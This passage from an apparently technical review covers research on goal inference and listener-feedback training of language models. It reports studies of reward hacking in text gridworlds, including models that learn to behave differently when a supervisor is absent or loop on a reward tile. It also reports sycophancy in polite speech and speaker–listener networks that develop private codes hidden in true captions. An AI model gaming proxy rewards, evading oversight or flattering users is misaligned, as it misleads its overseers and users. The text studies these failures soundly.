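Qiu and colleagues did rule out two simpler explanations. One is that any mistakes in the training data help, by stopping the model from memorizing answers. Gemma reached only 45% when the oracle recommended a random wrong flight 40% of the time, roughly as often as the Bayesian assistant errs. The other is that the Bayesian assistant helped because it started with the correct assumption that all kinds of user are equally common. The researchers replaced this assumption with a prior opposite to Gemma's own, which was also wrong about the simulated users. Gemma still reached 66%, more than it did with perfect answers.

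The training also carried over to tasks the models had not practised. On a web shopping task with real products, Gemma scored 54% untuned, 61% after training on correct flights and 73% after training on Bayesian guesses about flights. It scored 84% after training directly on shopping data.

With real people, the tuned models outperformed the exact Bayesian assistant. The Bayesian assistant assumes that users never make a choice that conflicts with their preferences, so a single inconsistent choice can permanently rule out the true preferences. Real participants often made choices that conflicted with their stated preferences. This is a simple case of the misspecification problem from the theory, and it affected the tuned models less. A Bayesian assistant that allowed for errors, as inverse reinforcement learning does with its noisy choosers, might have done as well as the tuned models.

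### Beliefs inside the tuned models

A model could match the Bayesian assistant's choices without representing the user's preferences. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked for such representations inside the same tuned models. Most of their results concern Gemma 2 9B. In the fifth round, the version trained on Bayesian guesses picked the same flight as the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. These figures measure agreement with the best guess from the evidence, which is not always the flight the user wanted.

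The two models also made different mistakes. When the Bayesian-trained model's choice differed from the assistant's, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice. For the model trained on correct answers, the figures were 48% and 26%.

To look for beliefs, the researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that try to predict something from a network's internal activity. Each probe predicted the Bayesian assistant's probabilities for the user's weight on one feature. In both tuned models, the probes began to work between layers 15 and 25 of Gemma's 42 layers. Error was measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. For the belief held before the final round, the error fell to 0.25 in the Bayesian-trained model and 0.40 in the other tuned model. Giving every weight the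 same probability would have given an error of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. The probes found almost nothing in the untuned model.

A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore changed the model's belief about the user and observed the effect on its recommendation. For a belief such as "this user likes long flights", they averaged the network's activity over the 500 training examples in which that belief was strongest. They then blended this average into the network's activity during a new conversation, at 33 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) and in eight neighbouring layers. They also made the equivalent change to the Bayesian assistant's beliefs.

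If the model uses its belief properly, its recommendation should switch to the assistant's new choice when the assistant's recommendation changes, and stay the same when it doesn't. The researchers averaged the success rates for the two cases, so a model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77, and the model trained on correct answers scored 0.52. Blending in a random pattern of the same strength had almost no effect. The comparison is a little unfair to the model trained on correct answers, because the researchers had chosen the layers and tokens to suit the Bayesian-trained one.

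Swapping beliefs between the models gave both an intermediate score of 0.61. The model trained on correct answers rose from 0.52, and the Bayesian-trained model fell from 0.77. The Bayesian-trained model's advantage therefore comes partly from better beliefs and partly from better use of them. A further test, which applied the exact decision rule to the beliefs that the probes had found, supports this. Agreement with the Bayesian assistant rose only from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained model but from 69% to 78% for the model trained on correct answers, so that model had learned more about the user than it used in its recommendations.

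The resemblance to Bayes' rule has limits. The Bayesian-trained model favours its chosen flight too strongly, giving it an average probability of 0.74, whereas the standard version of the assistant's choice rule gives its top flight 0.46. When editing the model's beliefs should have changed its recommendation, the model changed it 88% of the time for the largest changes in belief but only 66% for the smallest. The beliefs remain readable in the upper layers, but editing them there has no effect.

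The model also doesn't seem to update its beliefs one round at a time, as the written formula does. When the researchers blocked connections so that each recommendation could draw only on the previous round's feedback, agreement fell from 84% to 56%. It fell only to 68% when they instead let the final recommendation draw on all the earlier feedback at once. Neither restriction matches what the model normally does, but the second is closer.

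Editing beliefs had a smaller effect in Llama 3.1 8B and almost none in Qwen 2.5 7B, although probes could read the beliefs in both models. Good recommendations alone therefore do not show that a model keeps an estimate of the user's goal and acts on it.

### A reward that leaves something out

In the flight task, the evidence is a choice, and the model's explicit task is to infer the user's preferences. Inverse reward design is a harder problem in which the evidence is a reward function that someone wrote for a purpose. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) comes close to this problem with a text version of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small test worlds from 2017. Five of these worlds have both an observed reward, which an agent can earn and be trained on, and a hidden reward. The observed reward is the proxy, and the hidden reward is the true reward.

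Three of the worlds show how the two can differ:

- In Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden square. The observed reward includes a penalty for this only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always does.
- In Tomato Watering, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can also step onto a bucket that makes every tomato look watered.
- In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track. It earns observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also earn by stepping on and off one tile.

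Çağatan and Zhao gave four models a text map at each step, with up to 50 steps per game. The models had no special training for the task. The table shows average observed reward, then hidden reward.

| Model | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Boat Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | 10.7 / 3.6 | −19.0 / −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 9.4 / 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | −19.9 / −9.1 |
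| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | 7.8 / 3.8 | 24.1 / 48.4 |

In Absent Supervisor, every model scored higher on the observed reward than on the hidden one. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track as intended, while GPT-5-mini got stuck moving back and forth between two squares. A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. In another environment, a safe agent should not avoid a square that may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 there, about the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it mistook the square for an object to collect.

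Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored very badly on both observed and hidden reward. In Absent Supervisor, the two smallest models ended with a hidden reward near zero, well below their observed reward. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10, and the largest model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden. In Boat Race, models of every size learned to step on and off a single tile. The two larger models earned about 22 in observed reward and almost nothing in hidden reward.

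Training therefore opened a gap between the two rewards, as one would expect from the theorem on hackable proxies, but it did not make the hidden reward worse. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model's hidden reward started at −62.5, and in Boat Race all four models started between −23 and −29. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimization that raises the proxy while degrading the true objective. By that definition, these results look more like incomplete learning than reward hacking. Çağatan and Zhao use the term more broadly, for high observed reward without the intended result.

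They tried several remedies, besides using larger models:

- A training method that gives credit to individual steps rather than whole games led to the same behaviour.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two did not help.
- A small bonus for varied output changed nothing, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent.

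Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models fail to explore because they are competent enough to find a rewarding strategy immediately and never try the safe one. This explanation fits another of their worlds, where small models learned to walk into water because ending the game quickly lost less reward than wandering about. It fits the other two less well. In Absent Supervisor, the observed reward favours the short path when no supervisor is present, even for a model that has tried both paths. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of 24 by completing laps, hardly more than the 22 that the trained models earned by stepping on and off one tile, so more exploration would have given the trained models little reason to switch. None of the remedies gave the models any information about what the designer wanted.

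### What the prompts left out

The standard prompt tells the model that it is an agent in a gridworld, that the letter A marks its position, and that it can move up, down, left or right. It also shows the current map and the last few maps and moves. It does not state a goal, explain the other symbols, describe the reward or report the score. Çağatan and Zhao left these out partly so that models would not recognize a well-known safety test and repeat the safe answer. They also argue that designers can rarely list everything that counts as safe.

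This makes the results before training hard to interpret as reward hacking, because the models could not see any reward to exploit. They had to guess the task from the map. They also could not infer the designer's purpose from a proxy reward, as the robot in *Inverse Reward Design* does, because they were not shown the proxy. In Absent Supervisor, all four models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was present, which also suggests a failure to understand. A model that understood the penalty and was exploiting the supervisor's absence would have taken the longer path when the supervisor was present.

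One extra test comes closer to separating failure to infer the goal from willingness to ignore it. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its objective in Boat Race was to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had reached 48 without being told, so they conclude that the missing goal is not the main problem. But stating the goal closed more than half of the gap between the two models. The rest of the gap looks like a lack of skill, because the Instruct model's observed reward was also low, at 7, and a model that understood the goal but ignored it to gain reward should have earned more.

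With reinforcement learning, the observed reward does shape the model, even though the prompt never mentions it. The largest model in Absent Supervisor may have learned something closer to deliberate rule-breaking. Its observed reward of about 40 is near the maximum, which would be hard to reach without avoiding the penalty when the supervisor was present. Its hidden reward of 25 suggests that it still took the short path at other times. Even so, nobody had told it that the square was off limits when the supervisor was away, and the training rewarded it for behaving differently in the two cases.

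The gridworlds mostly measure what a model does when it has to guess the goal, and what it learns when the reward is wrong and nothing else indicates what the designer intended. To test whether a model can infer the goal from a designed reward, researchers would have to show it the reward function and the setting that function was written for, then move the model to a new setting. To test whether a model is willing to ignore the goal, they would have to state the goal clearly, confirm that the model understood it, and offer more reward for doing something else.

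### Informing and pleasing

The same mathematics can also run in the other direction, with the language model as the speaker whose goals someone else infers. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, used a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake that the speaker would give one star out of five, and asks how it tasted. The speaker chooses from eight phrases, consisting of four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". The value of a phrase u when the speaker's true opinion is s is:

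U(u, s) = ω_inf · ln L₁(s | u) + ω_soc · E[V(s) | u] + ω_pre · ln L₁(φ | u)

The first term rewards phrases that lead the listener to the speaker's true opinion. The second rewards phrases that please the listener by suggesting a high rating. The third rewards phrases that make the speaker appear to have a certain balance of motives, φ, where 1 is purely informative and 0 is purely kind. The three ω values weight these terms. The researchers estimated the weights and φ from the phrases a language model chose for each rating.

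By default, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI leaned towards appearing informative. Versions that reasoned before answering leaned further that way, with φ about 0.2 higher. Instructions shifted the balance in the expected directions, but by much more than the same instructions had shifted people. In the earlier human experiment, φ was 0.49 for people trying to be informative and 0.37 for people trying to be kind.

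When Murthy and colleagues instructed the models to make someone feel good, the models' estimated concern with appearing kind was strong, but their estimated weights on informing the listener and on actually pleasing them were low. The researchers suggest that this combination may be a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This remains a hypothesis because they did not check it against models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

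They also tracked two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, through preference training. Most of the change in the weights happened in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or training method. Feedback data that emphasized harmlessness led to more weight on pleasing, while data that emphasized truthfulness and following instructions led to more weight on informing.

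These weights describe choices among eight fixed phrases and may not carry over to open conversation. They still matter for interpreting an assistant's praise, because "not bad" means something different from a speaker who mainly wants to inform than from one who wants to please. A chatbot's operator can shift the balance between informing and pleasing with instructions the user never sees, leaving the user with the wrong idea of the chatbot's goals.

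## Training speakers on a model listener's success

The weights in the study of polite speech describe how a language model already chooses its words. Researchers can also change how it chooses them through listener feedback, which in its simplest form rewards a speaker whenever its listener succeeds. People are slow and expensive listeners, so another model usually acts as the listener during training, and people only test the trained speaker.

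### The reference game and the update

Most of this work uses a reference game, which goes like this:

1. The speaker sees a target picture and one or more other pictures, called distractors.
2. It produces an utterance about the target.
3. The listener sees the same pictures and the utterance, but not which picture is the target.
4. The listener picks a picture.
5. The speaker receives a reward, for example +1 if the pick was right and −1 if it was wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the speaker.

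The average reward for an utterance equals its present value in the mushroom model. Training therefore pushes towards a speaker with a horizon of one decision. The human model is now a neural network.

The usual algorithm, REINFORCE, changes the speaker's parameters θ after each round:

θ ← θ + η · r · ∇ log p(u)

Here r is the reward, p(u) is the probability the speaker gave to the utterance it produced, and η is the step size. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which θ must move to make that utterance more likely. The update makes the utterance more likely after a success and less likely after a failure.

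Suppose the target shows Jenny in a hat and the distractor shows Jenny without one, sitting in the same place. The speaker knows two captions. It produces "Jenny is sitting", which fits both pictures, 80% of the time and "Jenny has a hat" 20% of the time. Each caption has a score, and its probability is proportional to exp(score). When the speaker produces a caption of probability p, REINFORCE adds η · r · (1 − p) to that caption's score and subtracts the same amount from the other's. With η = 1, one round can end in three ways:

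| Caption | Listener's pick | Chance of this outcome | New probability of "Jenny has a hat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jenny is sitting" | Right, by luck | 40% | 14% |
| "Jenny is sitting" | Wrong | 40% | 27% |
| "Jenny has a hat" | Right | 20% | 55% |

The last column averages 28%, up from 20%. Single rounds are noisy because a lucky guess strengthens the vague caption, but over many rounds training favors the informative one.

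Some researchers use rewards of 1 and 0 instead, as in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026). The speaker then changes only after a success. In the example, the average change in the scores has the same direction but is half as large.

The update doesn't depend on what the words mean. If the listener happened to pick the right picture when given "Jenny is a tree", the update would reinforce that caption too.

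### Three kinds of drift

An early attempt to train an English-speaking model this way showed what can go wrong. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) used 10,000 cartoon scenes with about six human-written captions each. They trained several speakers, each alongside a listener that was learning too. They then tested the speakers with that partner, with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions, and with people. These are the results for pairs of similar pictures, where guessing would be right half the time:

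| How the speaker learned | Training partner | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| From reward alone, with meaningless symbols | 98% | – | 50% |
| From captions alone | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| From captions, then from reward | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for changing too much | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| From captions and reward together | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Reward only selects among captions | 92% | 81% | 81% |
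| The same, using a learned model of the listener | 83% | 84% | 86% |

A speaker's success with its training partner did not reliably predict its success with people. The speaker that did best with its partner was useless to people, and adding a reward to a finished captioning model made it less useful to them.

Lazaridou and colleagues call this departure from human language "language drift" and distinguish three kinds. Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar. One speaker, for example, began a caption with "it is camping camping". They measured structural drift by the log probability an ordinary language model assigns to the message. This was about −9 for the plain captioning model and −442 for this speaker, and the penalty raised the speaker's score to −12. In semantic drift, words stop matching the picture, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, people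 interpret a message differently from the listener the speaker trained with.

The last two speakers in the table avoided most of this because the captioning model stayed frozen. It proposed 20 captions, and the reward affected only which one the speaker chose. The better version multiplied the probability of each caption by the speaker's estimate of the chance that the listener would pick the target after hearing it. This is close to the speaker in the Rational Speech Acts framework, except that the model of the listener comes from the rewards.

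Drift is a fault in an assistant that has to talk to people, but it is the purpose of a simulation built to study how languages evolve. *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (2026) first teaches agents an artificial language and then rewards communicative success, so that the language can change if a different form works better.

### True captions with a private meaning

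Pragmatic drift is the hardest kind to detect, because it does not require a false or clumsy sentence. Lazaridou and colleagues demonstrated this with a speaker that could only choose among the captions people had written for the target. Every message was therefore fluent and true. They then let the reward adjust more and more of the two networks, including the parts that process the images:

| What the reward could change | Training partner | People |
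|---|---|---|
| The choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also the speaker's vision | 92% | 90% |
| Also the listener's vision | 96% | 88% |

The proxy reward rose by 8 points while the true reward fell by 4. In one test, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a person could only guess which one it meant. The model listener still picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the speaker and listener had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a darker image.

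Such a code is easy to construct. Suppose that "Mike has a hat" and "Mike is outside" are true of both pictures. The speaker can use the first sentence whenever the target is the darker picture and the second whenever it is the lighter one, so the choice of sentence identifies the target even though both sentences fit both pictures. The booking assistant also learned from a choice between true phrases, but it relied on a shared idea of how people choose words. The two networks have instead developed a private rule, which a test of fluency or accuracy would not reveal.

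Freezing the listener prevents the two networks from adapting to each other, but the speaker can still adapt to the listener's quirks. When Lazaridou and colleagues used the fixed listener's rewards to retrain the speaker that selects captions, its success with that listener rose from 81% to 93%. Its success with people rose only from 81% to 86%, so more than half of the improvement did not carry over to people.

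### Overconfident listeners

In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) traced one form of drift to listeners that are confident about utterances they have never encountered. Their game used three pictures of coloured shapes. They froze the listeners before training the speakers. The speaker's loss was −ln L(t | u), where L(t | u) is the probability the listener assigns to target t after utterance u. This loss is the negative of the utility in the Rational Speech Acts framework.

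They trained one speaker with only the 15 tokens that occur in the shape captions and another with the roughly 51,000 tokens of GPT-2, an early language model. Then they tested both on new games, with the training listener and with another listener that had learned from different examples:

| Speaker's vocabulary | Training listener | Held-out listener | Tokens that occur in the captions |
|---|---|---|---|
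| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| About 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The second speaker had found strings of irrelevant words that made one network pick the right picture but barely helped another network with the same kind of training. The first network was nearly certain of its choice when given such a string, whereas a well-calibrated listener would have divided its probability about evenly between the pictures.

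Their remedy was to average the predictions of several listeners, each trained separately. Three made-up listeners show why this helps. The numbers are the probabilities they give to the target:

| Utterance | Listener 1 | Listener 2 | Listener 3 | Average | Loss with listener 1 alone | Loss with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nonsense string | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 1.10 |
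| "red circle" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The nonsense string does slightly better than plain English with listener 1 alone but far worse with all three listeners, because the networks respond similarly to the captions they were trained on and differently to everything else.

Wang and colleagues tried up to 30 listeners, and the gap between training and held-out listeners narrowed as they added more. With 30 listeners, the share of the speaker's tokens that occur in the captions rose from 1% to 48%. They also tried a method that needs less compute, imitating an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of a single network. It did not help, because the network stayed just as overconfident.

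An ensemble can only correct errors on which its members differ. All the listeners here, including the held-out ones, had the same design and learned from the same kind of captions. No people took part, so the study shows that the speakers became less dependent on one network, but not that they became clearer to humans.

### People against automated listeners

Tang, Mao and Suhr made the comparison with people directly in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024). A speaker and a listener stand in different parts of a simulated room with three balls in it. The speaker sees one ball in blue and has to describe its location to the listener, who sees all three in red.

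They sampled one description for each of 200 scenes from LLaVA-1.5, an open model that takes images as well as text. Then they collected three choices per description from people and one from an automated listener, which was also LLaVA-1.5. Four training methods turned these choices into updates. The best one makes use of failures. If the listener picks the wrong ball, the method assumes that the words describe that ball better than the intended one, and rewards the speaker for the difference:

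reward = p(description | chosen ball) − p(description | intended ball)

The table shows how often people then found the right ball in 195 scenes:

| Training method | Automated choices | Human choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Contrast the chosen ball with the intended one | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| Learn from successes only | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| Treat every choice as correct | 62.1% | 66.0% |
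| Learn from the difference above | 66.7% | 69.2% |

Training on human choices gave better results than training on the model listener's choices with every method, but the advantage is hard to interpret because there were three times as many human choices. For the best method, the advantage is about five scenes. On a larger test set, the best speaker's score rose from 58.9% to 69.3%, ahead of GPT-4o at 67.1% but far behind human speakers at 90.6%.

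The automated listener was also surprisingly useful, given that it picked the right ball for fewer than half of LLaVA's own descriptions in the main evaluation. A listener can apparently be wrong much of the time and still provide a helpful signal, as long as the speaker trains on only a small batch of data. Tang and colleagues ran a single round of training, which gave the speaker little opportunity to exploit the listener's peculiarities.

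### Success at what cost

A reward for success alone gives the speaker no reason to be brief. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether communicative success could help a model learn language, as it presumably helps children. Their speaker reads a passage and summarizes it. A frozen listener sees only the summary and answers a question about the passage. The reward is the overlap between its answer and the correct one, minus an optional penalty:

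score = (1 − λ) · overlap − λ · (summary length / passage length)

When trained on the listener's success, a speaker that had seen only a small amount of text did not improve in any of four runs and soon produced nonsense. The signal had looked promising because the listener's answers got steadily worse when the researchers scrambled the words of the passages, so grammatical summaries should receive higher rewards.

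They had more success with a pretrained speaker, though it improved mainly by copying. With no length penalty, its summaries grew from about 50% of the passage's length to more than 70%. With a strong penalty, they lost their function words, such as "the" and "of". To see why, suppose λ is 0.5, and a summary in full sentences is half the passage's length and earns an overlap of 0.60. Its score is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. If dropping the function words cuts the length to 30% and the overlap to 0.55, the score rises to 0.275 − 0.15 = 0.125.

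A penalty based on how improbable the text is under the listener model did less damage to the sentences, but neither penalty improved the speaker's grammar. The models were small and the training lasted only 240 steps, so these results are weak evidence against the general idea.

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, had better results with a larger model and repeated games. Their speaker, based on Google's Gemma 3 12B, repeatedly describes the same four pictures, and both players see the earlier descriptions, guesses and targets. For each turn in training, the speaker produces four candidate descriptions, and a model listener guesses from each. Training then makes the shortest successful description more likely relative to any candidate that is longer or fails. For example, if "a boy flying a red kite" and "red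 kite" succeed but "kite" fails, training favors "red kite" over the other two.

The shortest successful candidate gets shorter as the game goes on because of the shared history. Once the listener has been given "a boy flying a red kite" and the answer, "red kite" is enough. The comparisons themselves never reward a description for being shorter than the one in the previous round.

People understood these shortened descriptions. Over a game with photographs, the messages became 41% shorter, while people's success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, abstract shapes with no standard names, the messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition of a photograph, people responded 52% faster than to a speaker that did not adapt.

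Both parts of the reward were necessary. A speaker trained on success alone was more accurate, but its messages grew by 7% over the game. A speaker trained on brevity alone did little better than chance with a model listener.

"Red kite" is a private convention in that a newcomer might not understand it. But the person has seen it develop, whereas the special meaning of "Mike has a hat" existed only in the weights of two networks. Vaduguru and colleagues also warn that an efficient speaker may leave out things the listener would want to know. A model that recommends products could learn to persuade people in few words by omitting the drawbacks.

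### Confidence that matches the facts

In a reference game, the speaker wants the listener to pick the target. But when a model answers a factual question, the listener should accept the answer only if it is right, so rewarding acceptance alone would train the model to be convincing whether or not it was correct. The same problem arises, with higher stakes, when training optimizes real users' ratings.

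The method in *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) avoids this by combining the listener's decision with the correct answer. The speaker model writes ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The listener, another language model, sees each response with the answer itself blanked out, so it has to judge by tone, detail and stated confidence. It then accepts or rejects the response. The researchers ranked the four possible outcomes as follows:

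| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Best | Third |
| Answer is wrong | Worst | Best (tied) |

Training on about 14,000 pairs of better and worse responses taught the speaker to sound confident when it was right and doubtful when it was wrong. For Mistral 7B, the listener had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a wrong one 54% of the time before training, barely above chance, and 74% of the time after. Training on correctness alone raised this to only 58%, so most of the gain came from including the listener's reaction.

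Five people then judged answers from Mistral 7B before and after this training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded questions whose answers the participants already knew, which left 79 questions for the model before training and 78 for the model after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

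People could now tell more often when the speaker was wrong, although it had not become more knowledgeable. The effect is large, but with five participants it is hard to say how well it would hold for other people.

The training had some odd side effects. The speaker declined to answer 25% of the questions, compared with 1% before, though the training examples contained no refusals. It also learned to express confidence through contempt. When asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered correctly, claimed 100% confidence and gave as its rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Neither the listener model's task nor the reward penalized rudeness.

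### Reasoning that other models can follow

Later work extended the idea from single answers to other kinds of output. One follow-up taught models when to accept and when to resist persuasion, and another used rewards for a whole group of models to improve calibration and tool use. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to the written reasoning that models produce before answering. This reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

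The speaker writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and pass each shortened version to three different listener models, which each continue the reasoning and give their own answer. The reward is the number of these nine answers that match the speaker's, whether or not the speaker was right.

To measure faithfulness, they added a hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is Option A", and looked at the cases where this changed the model's answer. A faithful model should mention the hint as a reason. The table shows averages over four reasoning benchmarks for Qwen3-14B:

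| Training | Accuracy | Mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Agreement and correctness in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| Agreement first, then correct answers separately | 53.0% | 68.4% |

Rewarding agreement alone made the model more faithful but less accurate. Rewarding agreement and correct answers together in a single reward made it worse on both measures than no training, apparently because the two signals interfered. The successful method trained the model on agreement first, then taught it correct answers in a separate step that left the reasoning out of the loss.

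Having several listeners also mattered. Most of the gains on the two benchmarks that Sivakumaran and colleagues tested disappeared with one randomly chosen listener. When the listeners were three copies of the speaker's own model, accuracy held up, but the hint measure improved much less. This fits the explanation for ensembles, since copies of one model probably share its tendencies and can follow steps that would confuse a different model.

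The speaker does not seem to have learned to state its answer in the first few lines, which could in principle earn the full reward because every listener would repeat that answer. On three of the four benchmarks, the model needed more of its reasoning to reach the right answer than before training, and on the fourth there was little change. Another language model rated the reasoning as slightly easier to read. All the listeners and judges were models, so it is unknown whether people would agree.

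### Changing the listener

If a speaker learns whatever its listener rewards, changing only the listener should change the language. Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Know your audience* with two frozen listeners that differed only in what they could see. The speaker earned a reward when the first listener found the target and the second did not. When the second listener saw only the top-right corner of each picture, the speaker talked about objects elsewhere. The speaker stopped mentioning colours when the second listener saw a blurred picture, and mentioned almost nothing but colours when that listener saw everything in grey.

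With real photographs, a caption about a cyclist turned into "a red and white". By the end of training, both listeners, including the one the speaker was supposed to help, were much worse at finding the target than at the start. But the gap between them had grown, and the reward measured only that gap.

*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, by Wright and Suhr (2026), looks for a listener that behaves more like a person. Its authors trained a model on eye-tracking data to predict where people look in a photograph as they hear each word of a description. One of their rewards pays each word for the progress it produces:

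reward for a word = (distance from target before − distance after) / starting distance

If the gaze starts 100 pixels from the target, and "man" brings it to 60, that word earns 0.4. If "pink" takes it the rest of the way, it earns 0.6, and any words after that earn nothing. The speakers all started from the same vision-language model, Molmo 7B, and people tested the results:

| Speaker | People find the target | Words | Seconds to find it |
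|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Ordinary listener, reward for final success | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Gaze listener, reward if the gaze ever reaches the target | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Gaze listener, reward for each word's progress | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Human-written descriptions | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Training the speaker on an ordinary model's success clearly helped people here, by almost 11 points. So the early failures with people can be avoided when the speaker and listener both start from a strong model and the speaker is kept from moving too far from its starting point. Without that limit, one of the gaze-trained speakers ended up producing descriptions of one or two tokens, even as its reward kept rising.

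Training with the gaze listener made the speaker's descriptions shorter, but no model speaker matched people in both brevity and accuracy. Gaze may not be necessary for brevity, since a simple length penalty halved the length of the success-trained speaker's descriptions with almost no loss of accuracy when the listener was another model. Wright and Suhr did not test that version with people. The benefits of gaze also did not carry over consistently to two other vision-language models.

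The most direct comparison keeps the reward for each word's progress and replaces the gaze listener with the ordinary one. The resulting speaker did better with a separate model listener (52.1% against 51.4%) but worse with people (73.9% against 75.5%). The differences are small, but a plausible reason for them is that the ordinary listener can find an object from its coordinates in the image, which people cannot do, so it can reward a description that is useless to a person. A speaker's success with a model listener is evidence of its success with people only to the extent that the model understands and misunderstands the same descriptions they do.

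## Training assistants on users' reactions

A listener in a reference game picks either the right picture or the wrong one, but an assistant user's reactions are harder to interpret. The user may give a reply a thumbs-up, keep talking, abandon the conversation or come back the next day, and a company can use any of these as listener feedback.

Assistants can be trained on several signals. Approval of one reply is a user's or paid annotator's opinion of it right after reading it. Approval over time includes a rating of a whole conversation, a rating given after the results are known, and the user's decision to return. Success at the user's task means that the code runs, or that the product has the feature the user needed, regardless of what the user thinks of the assistant. Task success is usually closest to the true reward, but measuring it requires knowing what the user was trying to do.

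### Training on hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on users' approval of single replies. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, and do so for about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. They then trained a version of Llama 3 70B on a mix of predicted hearts, a helpfulness score based on annotators' preferences, and a safety score. They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each. The versions differed only in the weight given to hearts.

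| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes appeared because people often leave a heart when they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. One version answered a greeting with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

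Meta's researchers had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with longer-term use. When new users gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the chatbot's replies on their first day, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. But nobody had trained that chatbot to collect hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that training for more hearts will keep people coming back. A chatbot that keeps saying goodbye might well drive them away.

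### Looking ahead to the user's goal

An assistant trained on approval of single replies has little reason to ask a question, since a question postpones the answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, instead score each reply by how the rest of the conversation is likely to go. If h is the conversation so far, m is a possible reply and f is a simulated continuation, the "multiturn-aware reward" is:

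MR(m) = E[R*(h, m, f)], averaged over the simulated continuations

R* = task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + judge's rating

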